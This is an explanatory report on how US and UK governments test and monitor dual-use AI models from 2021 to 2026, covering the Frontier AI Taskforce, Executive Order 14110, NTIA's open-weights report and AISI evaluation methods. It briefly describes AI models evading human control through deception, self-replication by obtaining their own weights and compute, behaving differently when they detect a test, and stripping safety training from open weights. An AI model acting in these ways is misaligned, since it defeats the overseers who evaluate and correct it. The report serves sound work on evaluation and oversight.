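# How governments monitor, evaluate and respond to dual-use AI models

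## Why governments began testing AI models themselves, 2021 to 2023

Governments test AI models to find out what a company's AI system can do, above all whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, so that officials can act before the harm occurs. The United States announced an institute for this work on 1 November 2023, and the United Kingdom launched one the next day. Until then, the companies that built the most advanced models did most of the testing, and governments could not check the results.

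### Terms

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. A group at Stanford University introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), which gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as one example. Users could describe a new task to GPT-3 in ordinary words, and it would often do a passable job. OpenAI had not trained it specifically to do this and had not expected that it could.

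Training an AI model produces a set of numbers, called weights, that determine the model's output for any given input. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it by training it further. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights on its own servers and sold access through an online service, so it can cut off a customer. This makes GPT-3 a closed-weight model. Llama 2 is an open-weight model because Meta put its weights online for download in July 2023, and Meta cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

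Dual-use means useful for ordinary purposes and also for serious harm. Finding flaws in software is one example. In the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the American order on AI discussed below, President Biden told the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security to try using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in government software. The order also lists automated vulnerability discovery as a danger.

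Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. For example, a developer can train a chatbot to refuse when someone asks how to make a nerve agent. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that safeguards could not stop determined people from misusing the models available at the time. Someone who has a model's weights may be able to train it to stop refusing.

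An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Red-teaming is an evaluation in which the testers act as attackers looking for flaws. The nonprofit ARC Evals worked with the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic to test, before release, whether their systems could copy themselves and adapt without human help.

### What officials could not see

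A developer can examine a model at every stage of its training, but officials who have no arrangement with the company can't examine it until its public release. Few officials would have known what to look for even with earlier access. In June 2023, the investor Ian Hogarth took charge of a new British AI taskforce inside a science department of roughly 1,500 civil servants. Hogarth wrote in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) that only one of them was a researcher on the most advanced models, with three years' experience.

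Writing a law also takes longer than building a model. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* links the new institutes to the Collingridge dilemma, an old problem in technology policy. While a government waits to learn what a technology does, the technology spreads and intervening becomes harder. One way out of this dilemma is to learn about the technology faster. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knows it exists.

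Developers did not fully understand their own models. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that researchers lacked a clear understanding of how foundation models work, when they fail and even what they can do. If a government only asks companies to report what they know, it learns nothing about abilities that the companies never looked for. Companies also cannot run some tests, because these require secret knowledge about weapons that only a state holds.

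### Whittlestone and Clark's proposal

Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic set out an early plan for dealing with this in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They proposed that governments build a permanent capacity to measure and monitor AI, much as they track inflation or road traffic. They used "measurement" to mean gathering information that reduces uncertainty, such as how well a system performs a task, and "monitoring" to mean doing this repeatedly so that changes become visible. For example, if officials saw that AI was getting better at attacking computer systems much faster than at defending them, they would have a reason to fund defence.

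Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to monitor both systems already in use and abilities still emerging from research. For systems in use, their example was a 2019 study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant differences in accuracy between demographic groups. The year before, an academic project called Gender Shades had audited a handful of commercial systems, and IBM changed its product in response. Both were periodic audits, but companies keep updating their products after an audit is over, so Whittlestone and Clark wanted such results continuously.

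To monitor emerging abilities, they proposed counting research papers by field, following scores on standard tests and tracking the data, money, talent and computing power that go into AI development. These inputs can change before performance does, so they are useful as a warning. They argued that a language model's potential for benefit and harm is directly related to the computing power used to develop it. A government that knew where large amounts of computing power were in use would therefore have some idea of who was about to deploy a powerful system. Two years later, American officials tied a legal duty to the amount of computing power used in development.

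Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments run the scheme themselves. Universities and firms could do part of the work under contract, but officials would set the aims and keep the core datasets and tools. They expected this to train public servants in the technology and tie the results more closely to decisions. Their main worry about implementation was that a measurement office would produce work nobody in government used. They advised starting with small pilots for particular policy needs. One such pilot could be a competition to find weaknesses in widely used computer vision systems.

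Whittlestone and Clark thought that monitoring AI would let governments check whether products complied with regulation, publish rankings that would push companies to improve, compare their country's research with that of others, direct funding and get early warning of risks. The European Union had by then proposed an AI law that would require high-risk systems to pass conformity assessments. Whittlestone and Clark pointed out that such a law needs agreed ways of measuring safety or fairness, and that without government involvement industry might end up setting those measures.

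Compared with what governments set up in 2023, the proposal asked for modest access to companies' systems. Whittlestone and Clark stated that officials should see no more of a company's systems than an ordinary customer could. This limit would avoid disputes over trade secrets and require little new law, but officials would learn nothing about models not yet on sale. The plan also relied heavily on openly published research, so a company could escape notice by publishing less. Its examples were mostly about bias, competitiveness and research funding, and weapons hardly appeared.

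They also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would deploy harmful systems unchecked, policymakers would face unpleasant surprises and legislate in a hurry, and private interests would pay for measurement schemes that suited them. Clark's employer develops the models in question, so the warning came partly from inside the industry. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT came as something of a surprise in November 2022, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, later called its release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The episode does not show whether the plan would have helped, because no government had adopted it by then.

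### The British taskforce, April to October 2023

Britain's first large commitment was only partly about safety. The UK government's press release *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* (24 April 2023) announced a Foundation Model Taskforce based on the country's Covid-19 vaccine taskforce. Ministers wanted Britain to have its own foundation model capabilities and to spread the use of these models through the economy. They earmarked the money for infrastructure and public service procurement.

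By September the government had renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, "frontier" being the usual word for the most advanced models, and its emphasis had shifted to evaluating risk. Hogarth described its job as building a research team inside government that could do this. He argued that a neutral party had to develop the tests, because otherwise the companies would be assessing their own models. In June several AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's laboratory DeepMind, had promised the taskforce early and deeper access to their models. This was much more than the ordinary customer's access that Whittlestone and Clark had thought sufficient.

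Hogarth wrote that persuading leading researchers to join the Frontier AI Taskforce was the hardest part of the job. He measured progress by the team's combined years of experience in frontier AI research, which rose from 3 in June to 50 after eleven weeks and 150 by 30 October, according to the Taskforce's second progress report (2023). This measure is crude, since it counts experience rather than completed tests, but it shows how little expertise the team started with. The government could not match industry pay, so it recruited on the importance of the mission and drew on expertise from eleven partner organisations, including ARC Evals. It also backed a new supercomputer at Bristol, because public researchers had far less computing power than those in companies.

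On 26 October 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Britain would set up an AI safety institute, bringing the case for government testing to a wider audience (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He argued against leaving the tests to developers because competition pushes them to build the best models quickly, they do not always understand what their models might become capable of, and only governments can properly assess risks to national security. He declined to legislate, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". But until Britain passed such laws, the government's understanding would depend on access that companies could withdraw.

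### Executive Order 14110

Four days after that speech, President Biden signed an order that made reporting compulsory. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" starts from features of construction: broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters (in effect, weights) and usefulness across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives these examples:

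- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in many kinds of target
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards that made it refuse every dangerous request, because the definition was based on the model's underlying capabilities.

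Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to order the Commerce Department to impose the reporting duty within 90 days. Companies that were developing such models, or had shown an intent to, would have to tell the government about current and planned training, who held the weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from theft or tampering. They would also have to hand over the results of red-teaming, for which NIST was to write guidance. Until it did, companies would have to report the results of any red-teaming they had already done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of tools to influence real or virtual events.

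The definition depends on dangerous abilities, which nobody can measure in a model that does not exist yet. The order therefore set an interim threshold based on computing power, which a developer can estimate before training begins. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report the location and total computing power of any large computing cluster whose machines sat in one data centre, had fast enough connections and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at exactly that speed, a cluster would reach the general threshold in about eleven and a half days and the biological one in under 17 minutes.

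Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor guide to what a particular model can do. Better training methods or data can produce the same ability with fewer operations, and the separate figure for biology suggests that no single number fits every kind of danger. Biden's order therefore required the Commerce Department to replace the interim figures with its own technical conditions and keep them up to date. The reporting duty had other limits. Before NIST published its guidance, a company that had run no tests had no results to hand over. The reporting section also did not allow the government to delay or forbid a release.

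Biden's order treated open-weight models separately. It asked the Commerce Department to consult the public on the risks and benefits of dual-use foundation models whose weights are widely available, and to report within 270 days with policy recommendations. The order cited the benefits for innovation and safety research, as well as the danger that users would remove the safeguards. The request led to the government's July 2024 report on open-weight models.

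President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Later that month, he issued an order directing officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one (Federal Register, 2025).

### Two institutes and the Bletchley summit

The order gave the Commerce Department a lot of testing work, and the department set up the US AI Safety Institute to do it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) announced that the institute would be part of NIST and would evaluate the most advanced models, develop standards for testing them and provide researchers with places to run tests. The government renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026. NIST writes standards and does not regulate companies, so the institute started without enforcement powers.

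Britain launched its own institute on 2 November, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park. The Frontier AI Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), and Hogarth remained chair. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. It would do research, share information and evaluate models, including open-weight ones, for dual-use abilities, effects on society, the strength of their safeguards and any tendency to escape human control. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept its initials.

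According to its founding paper, AISI was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and took no responsibility for decisions to release a model. The paper also states that evaluations might fail to find the limits of a model's abilities, so a reassuring result could mean that the testers had missed something. The hope was that evaluations would lead to better-informed decisions and give some early warning.

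AISI's work depended on companies giving it access, which the summit addressed in a statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Ten countries and the European Union took part in the session behind it, with companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The governments recognised that they had a growing role in making sure outside evaluations take place, before and after release, and planned to share results where they safely could. China had signed the summit's broader declaration on AI risks, along with the United States and others, but is not listed as a participant in the testing statement.

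Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, welcomed AISI in terms close to those of the 2021 proposal. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* quotes him calling "government capacity to measure and monitor" models critical. The agreement on testing was voluntary. The statement set no date by which a company had to hand over a model, did not specify how much of the model testers could see, and set no consequence for a bad result. According to Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*, Sunak thought binding requirements would probably be necessary one day but preferred to move quickly without them. AISI first had to prepare its tests for the models that companies would release in 2024.

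## The 2024 American strategy: monitor, evaluate and keep the means to act

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, wrote the report on open-weight models that President Biden had ordered. NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024, received 332, held two public events, and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) on 30 July. The report advised the government to leave the weights of existing models unrestricted, watch for specific dangers and build the capacity to act on them.

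NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, recalled that there had been "a strong narrative about risk" a year earlier and said the report reflected "a more balanced view" (O'Brien, 2024, *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now*). Open-source AI also had support in the Republican Party, where JD Vance, then Donald Trump's running mate, had spoken strongly in favour of it.

### Marginal risk

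Once people download a model's weights, they can use it without the developer seeing what they do. NTIA cited an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping the model's performance. Some developers also release models without relying on a hosting site that could take them down. The French company Mistral, for example, released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

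NTIA judged these models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond what people could already do without them. It counted a risk as marginal only if all of these held:

- The risk is greater with open-weight models than with closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to meet the definition in Biden's order.
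- It comes from future releases, over and above the weights already in circulation.

NTIA applied the same test to benefits. Commenters generally accepted this approach. In a joint comment with Princeton researchers, the AI institute Stanford HAI (2024) reviewed the evidence of marginal risk in seven areas, including phishing, cyberattacks, biological weapons and voice cloning.

Because the test compares a model with weights already in circulation, a model that is just as dangerous as one already released adds little risk and therefore scores low. NTIA wrote that the test did not make it wise to distribute an unsafe model merely because equally unsafe ones existed.

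In mid-2024, NTIA found that no available model, open or closed, helped people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more than information already on the internet did. It expected this could change with models trained on specialised data or better at reasoning in several steps. The marginal risk of cyberattacks was unclear at the time, and NTIA thought help with phishing might be the largest part of that risk in the near term.

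The evidence also revealed little about what the next release would add, because researchers mostly study models that developers have already released. Their results give a baseline, but more studies of the same kind would not fill this gap. NTIA concluded that it could show neither that restrictions were warranted nor that they never would be.

### Three policies

NTIA considered restricting access to the weights, monitoring the models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It set out the advantages and drawbacks of each in the chapter *Policy Approaches*.

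Restriction could mean a ban on publishing certain weights, export controls, licences for firms that receive the weights, or a staged release in which the developer widens access as it learns about the effects. Such measures would make it harder for malicious people to build on a powerful model. For example, withholding a model trained on biological data might make a weapon harder to design. Restriction might also stop rival countries from using American models to catch up.

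NTIA also listed arguments against restricting the publication of model weights. Restrictions could slow research, including safety research, and reduce outside scrutiny of advanced models. Investment and talent might move abroad. The danger would remain if other countries kept publishing weights. A rule that applied only to large models would also miss harms that small ones already cause, such as AI-generated sexual images of children. Some commenters argued that publishing weights is a form of speech that the First Amendment protects.

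Accepting openness would impose the least regulation on developers, and actively promoting it could add subsidies or favourable procurement rules. Small businesses and university researchers would gain most. But NTIA thought this policy would limit the government's ability to understand the risks as they developed or to prepare measures against them. It could also make many of those risks worse, and the government might have to spend more on areas such as cyber defence.

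Monitoring would let the country keep the benefits of open models while officials acquired staff, knowledge and infrastructure, and it would let them target any intervention at a specific danger. NTIA listed many drawbacks for this approach too. The risks of open weights would remain in the meantime, and monitoring would require significant investment across many agencies. Companies would have to report more, which would burden small ones most, and mandatory disclosures might expose trade secrets. If done badly, monitoring could spend public money without reducing much risk.

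NTIA chose monitoring because it considered the evidence too limited to justify a ban on publishing model weights. It thought a ban would keep the evidence limited, because researchers and regulators would lose a way of learning about the technology while the balance of risks and benefits was still changing. Monitoring also kept open the possibility of restricting future models.

### The risk portfolio

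In the chapter *Recommendations*, NTIA described a cycle in which the government collects evidence, compares it with thresholds set in advance and then acts if necessary. A portfolio of risks holds the cycle together. For each risk in it, including unlikely ones, officials would keep:

- one or more leading indicators, which are measurements that signal the risk before the harm occurs
- a threshold for each indicator
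- a set of possible responses

An indicator can be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate things outside the computer it runs on, or social, such as how widely people have adopted a system or how easily they can buy a material that a weapon requires. When an indicator reaches its threshold, the government "should consider intervening", but intervention is not automatic. NTIA also wanted officials setting the thresholds to consider the benefits of open models and the legal difficulty of enforcing a restriction.

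NTIA recommended collecting data for the indicators through government research, grants for outside research, standard methods for testing models, and independent or government audits. Officials would encourage audits and require them where appropriate and allowed by law. NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which dual-use models should be tested before anyone publishes their weights. This is the part of the plan that could identify a dangerous model before its release, but NTIA did not say who would have to comply or what would happen after a bad result.

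### Closed models as an early signal

NTIA emphasised testing closed models, even though its report was about open ones. The most advanced models were closed, and NTIA expected open models to show similar abilities within months or years. If a closed model can already help someone plan a cyberattack, officials have some warning that an open one will too, and they can still restrict access to the closed model or prepare defences.

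NTIA called the length of that warning the policymaking runway. It is the time between leading closed models gaining a capability and open-weight models gaining the same one. Restrictions on open weights work best during this period, because afterwards it may be impossible to remove the capability from circulation completely. NTIA therefore wanted the government to keep measuring the runway, for instance by comparing open and closed models on complex tasks over time.

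Commenters disagreed about the runway's length. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about a year and a half, the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year, and Meta said no general estimate was possible. Some of the disagreement came from how people counted. Stability AI, which publishes open models, said open models took about eight months to rival OpenAI's GPT-3.5, citing Llama 2. That implies a start in about November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, counted from March 2022 to the release of Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023 and got roughly two years, an estimate it called naive (MIRI 2024). A government that wanted to use the runway as an indicator would first have to decide which release to start from and what counts as matching it.

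Forecasts varied too. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, expected that rising training costs, greater secrecy and scarce data could widen the gap. Mistral had just withheld the weights of its newest large model, which looked like an early example. Hugging Face (2024), a company that hosts open models, pointed out that a comparable open model had followed every recent prominent closed one. The gap has since narrowed, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026).

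### Why size is a poor guide

NTIA accepted the parameter counts and computing thresholds in Biden's order as a way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but not as the sole measure. In its main example, Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and came out after Biden signed the order, outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 70B on a number of standard tests. Only the larger model meets the order's size requirement of "tens of billions" of parameters.

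Specialised models make the problem worse. Evo, a model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins, seemed to NTIA to fit most of the definition, but it has about 7 billion parameters. Some biological design tools have only a few hundred million. People can also make deepfake videos with models that run on a home computer.

NTIA proposed a longer list of factors, including training data, the range of tasks a model can perform, how many people use it and its test results. It gave no formula for combining them and said their importance would vary with the situation. This approach is more accurate than a single number but harder to apply, because a developer cannot predict before training how officials will weigh ten factors in its case.

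It is also unclear whether a threshold should rise or fall as training gets cheaper. NTIA noted that a rule should cover smaller models if they become more capable. But if a great many people can then train such models, a broad rule may be impossible to enforce, and a narrower one would be better.

### The weapon example

The appendix to the NTIA report contains a worked example about the risk that AI models make an attack within the United States more likely by letting more people, and smaller teams, make a weapon. NTIA did not specify the type of weapon.

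The example uses two indicators. The first is how much education a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help, from a specialised doctorate down to an average adult's education. The second is where the person can get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. To measure these, experts in the relevant science would red-team the leading open and closed models. They would look at how much each model helps, what equipment the work requires, and whether the model finds a way to use materials that are easier to buy.

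Officials would then look up the result in a grid, which lists restrictions on models, restrictions on materials, and controls on fine-tuning. The restrictions on models are withholding open weights and limiting access to certain classes of closed models. The controls on fine-tuning would stop customers from using a developer's online service to train a closed model further on dangerous data.

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
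|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
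| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

If tests show that someone with a master's degree could make the weapon with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the law already regulates the materials heavily and an average person could still succeed, the only response in the grid is to restrict models, presumably because little more can be done about the materials. If only people with doctorates could succeed, the grid never includes restrictions on models.

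NTIA meant the grid as an illustration and said specialists should write the real ones, but it shows where the difficult judgements lie. Someone has to decide whether a person with a master's degree "can" make the weapon, which may take an expensive trial or an expert's opinion. Where a cell lists several responses, the grid has no rule for choosing among them, and the agency may decide not to recommend any. Controls on fine-tuning closed models don't restrict someone who has downloaded an open one.

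### Acting on the evidence

NTIA set a high threshold for intervention. It wanted the government to consider acting when the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits, and to require significant evidence before restricting access to models. The strongest measure would keep a model from the public entirely, even through an online service. A weaker one would let people use a model through such a service but not download it. The government could also require hosting sites to remove restricted weights, or let only approved researchers have them.

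NTIA thought the most effective measures would often not involve model weights. Depending on the risk, the government might restrict physical materials, improve filters for phishing emails, limit access to data about dangerous weapons or help victims of AI-generated abuse. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, defended this approach with a historical example. When bank robbers such as John Dillinger began to use getaway cars, the government gave law enforcement new resources rather than banning cars.

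The analogy works for harms that police or engineers can limit afterwards, but it is less reassuring for biological weapons, because even one successful attack may do unacceptable harm.

NTIA did not examine in detail whether the government had the legal power to restrict weights. It mentioned the Export Administration Act as one possible source of authority, and the Commerce Department used export controls against closed models in 2026. NTIA expected courts to be more tolerant of a restriction based on something a model does, such as evading human control, than of one based on what it expresses.

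### The value of waiting

Waiting is most useful when a decision is uncertain and time will bring better information. NTIA believed that both were true in 2024. An immediate ban on open weights would sacrifice research and competition, and the government wouldn't know whether it had prevented any harm. If it waited, it could still ban a later class of models, with better evidence and a narrower rule.

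Many commenters wanted at least this much restraint. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises about thirty comments, most of them favourable to openness. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, said restrictions had serious drawbacks and comparatively little benefit. The software company Databricks wanted open weights allowed even for the most advanced models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz suspected that some warnings about open models came from AI companies trying to protect themselves from competition. Several of the firms that argued for openness also had a commercial interest, because they publish open models, invest in companies that use them or sell services based on them.

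The main objection, which Withers and MIRI both made, is that waiting preserves the option to restrict a model only until its weights go online. Because a government can lift a ban but can't undo a release, someone who mainly wants to keep options open might instead hold back powerful models until the evidence is available.

NTIA's answer depends on the claims that restrictions also do lasting damage, because research slows and talent leaves, and that releases produce the evidence. The second claim is only partly right. Researchers learn things from open weights that they cannot learn through an online service. Withers, who was worried about open release, noted that access to weights seems to help researchers find particularly strong attacks on models. But evaluators can test whether a closed model helps with weapons before anyone publishes its weights, and developers can see misuse of closed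 models better. OpenAI (2024) reported that it and Microsoft had found and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using its models. If the weights had been open, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware, where OpenAI could not have monitored them.

A model can also cross a threshold after release. MIRI warned that users might make a seemingly harmless model dangerous by finding new ways to prompt or train it, or by connecting it to other software. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that, less than a month after Evo's release, someone had trained the model further on data about the shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The center concluded that a developer's choice to leave out dangerous abilities is far from final when the weights are public.

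As a remedy, OpenAI proposed testing modified versions before release, including versions deliberately trained to be harmful. This helps, but testers can only try the modifications they think of. MIRI added that no test at the time could rule out a dangerous ability, and that models might behave differently if they detected a test.

MIRI and NTIA were closer on the facts than their recommendations suggest. MIRI believed that current models probably did not pose catastrophic risks, and it saw the value of outside research as a reason to make them more open. But the two differed on the burden of proof. MIRI wanted developers to publish weights only if they could be confident that no significant harm would follow, while NTIA wanted the government to restrict weights only on significant evidence of risk. NTIA said the evidence was insufficient either way, and in that case developers could publish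 weights under its rule but not under MIRI's.

The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) combined the two positions by recommending both better monitoring and forecasting and a ban on releasing the weights of high-risk models. NTIA's proposal to test certain models before their weights became public could have had a similar effect if the government had made the tests compulsory and made release depend on the results.

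Without such a rule, the strategy depends on speed. Suppose officials need three months to confirm that a closed model has a dangerous ability and nine more to put a restriction into force. That is fast enough if open models take eighteen months to gain the same ability, but too slow if they take six. If an open model gains the ability first, officials have no lead time. NTIA acknowledged a version of this problem when it wrote that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after developers had released the models.

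OpenAI drew a different lesson from the same difficulty. It expected today's most advanced abilities to spread widely eventually, whatever any one developer decided, and recommended preparing in the meantime. Operators of power grids and other infrastructure could get early access to a model to fix weaknesses in their systems, and companies that make DNA to order could screen their orders more carefully. Having little time does less damage to this plan, because each defence is useful even if it is late. But some defences take years to build, and there are no defences against some dangers.

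### Cost and capacity

Cost was an argument against monitoring even for people who accepted its aims. OpenAI suggested that developers should assess catastrophic risks only for models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to make. Testing adds a small fraction to the cost of those models, but it might take a substantial part of the budget for a small training run and discourage new developers. A cost threshold is a sensible way to limit the burden on general-purpose models, but it has the same weakness that NTIA found in size limits, because a cheap model trained on biological data could pose a greater risk than an expensive chatbot.

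NTIA wrote that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks, and a large part of its advice was about building that capacity. It wanted the government to hire technical specialists, social scientists, lawyers and policy analysts, and to make agencies work together, but it set no budget or deadline. Until the government did this, US policy would in practice be close to the hands-off approach NTIA had rejected, because developers could publish weights while nobody in government was ready to measure the effects or respond to them.

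### What the government carried out

The advice not to restrict open weights took effect immediately because it required no government action. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's export control agency issued a rule on the spread of AI technology. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025), the rule placed a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

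Later in 2024, the US AI Safety Institute began testing leading closed models before their release, which provides the early signal NTIA had asked for. NIST, the institute's parent agency, drafted guidelines for developers of dual-use foundation models, with appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks. The guidelines are voluntary, although NTIA had wanted the government to require audits where it could.

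Other parts of the plan depended on Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. NTIA had called the order's reporting requirement one of the government's significant steps towards better evidence, and had urged the government to continue the hiring drive that the order began.

No portfolio of risks like the one NTIA described appears to be public. The nearest equivalent to one of its thresholds is in Executive Order 14409 of 2026, which uses a classified level of cyber capability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Outsiders cannot check what that level is or whether a model reaches it.

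Whether the government would apply its checks to open-weight models remained in dispute. The Tech Policy Press opinion article *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* urged the administration to include them in any risk assessment programme it set up. It conceded that some of the most disturbing examples of AI risk had come from closed models, but argued that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights. It also called on Congress to make the assessments permanent and mandatory.

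## How government evaluators test models and what they have found, 2024 to 2026

NTIA's strategy assumed that officials could measure what AI models do. By February 2024, Britain's AISI had begun testing models before their release. Later that year, AISI and the US AI Safety Institute jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), its first public analysis of trends, draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems.

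### Kinds of test

Evaluators choose a harm and work out which skills it would require. For example, to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet, AISI wrote tasks for four stages: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy there and keeping that copy running. In one task, the model must pass a financial service's identity checks.

AISI uses several kinds of test, some much closer to the real harm than others:

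- Question sets measure knowledge. AISI has private sets in biology and chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions about subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique.
- Long written tasks ask the model for something a person could use, such as step-by-step instructions for an experiment.
- Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal. In a "capture the flag" task, it must break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text, the flag.
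- Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks, where an attack takes many steps across several machines.
- Safeguard tests measure how much time and skill an expert needs to get forbidden help from a model.
- Trials with human participants compare people who have a model with people who don't.

Question sets are inexpensive and quick to repeat, but a model that answers them well may still be of little help to someone in a laboratory. Trials come closest to measuring how much a model helps, but they take months.

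Specialists write or check the harder tasks. AISI built its most difficult cyber range with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review the design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI grades models' laboratory instructions on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means an essential part is missing. It then had some instructions carried out in a real laboratory to check that the scale was sound.

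### Running the test

A developer usually gives AISI online access to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model. AISI may get this access before the public release, and the safeguards may differ from those in the public version. In its most sensitive cyber tests, AISI has the developer's filters switched off to measure the model's underlying ability. The results therefore describe what someone could do after bypassing the filters or stealing the weights.

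The testers then try to get the best performance from the model, a step called elicitation. They connect it to a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and divide a job into parts. Two weeks of work on the scaffold for one leading model raised its success rate on a set of AISI's cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Testers measure how much work a model has done in tokens, the small pieces of text it reads and writes. The improved scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the old one needed.

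Human scores make a model's score easier to interpret. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on AISI's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions, so these tests are hard even for specialists. In cyber, AISI compares models with people by how long tasks take human experts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it has timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its main set and uses experts' estimates for the rest.

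Capture-the-flag tasks are simple to score because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. AISI often uses other AI models to grade written answers, and it has had to study how reliable those grades are.

AISI normally runs each model ten times on each task and calculates a success rate per task. It calculates the error bar for the average by dividing the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of tasks. The error bar indicates how much the average might change with a different selection of similar tasks. It doesn't account for the possibility that the whole set is unlike a real attack.

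A low score can also come from a broken tool or a model that refused to try, so testers check the transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a systematic check of 6,390 transcripts for such faults. The American half of the o1 test, which used a public collection of capture-the-flag tasks called Cybench, also included a transcript review (US AISI, 2024).

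AISI tells developers about weaknesses in their safeguards so the developers can fix them, and it checks some models against the danger thresholds their developers have set. It uses its measurements of cyber progress to inform government planning, and the NCSC turns them into advice for businesses. AISI shares less with the public, leaving model names and the details of high-risk tasks out of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so outsiders can't repeat those tests.

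### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI found rapid improvement in every area it tested:

| Test | Earlier result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice | Under 9% success (late 2023) | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person more than an hour | Under 5% success (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Tasks related to self-replication | Under 5% success (early 2023) | Over 60% |
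| Biology questions, compared with experts | 40% below (2022) | 60% above |

In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level cyber tasks, which usually require more than ten years of experience. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. Models did worse on a cyber range with nine flags, where they increasingly found the easiest of the first three flags but rarely the other two.

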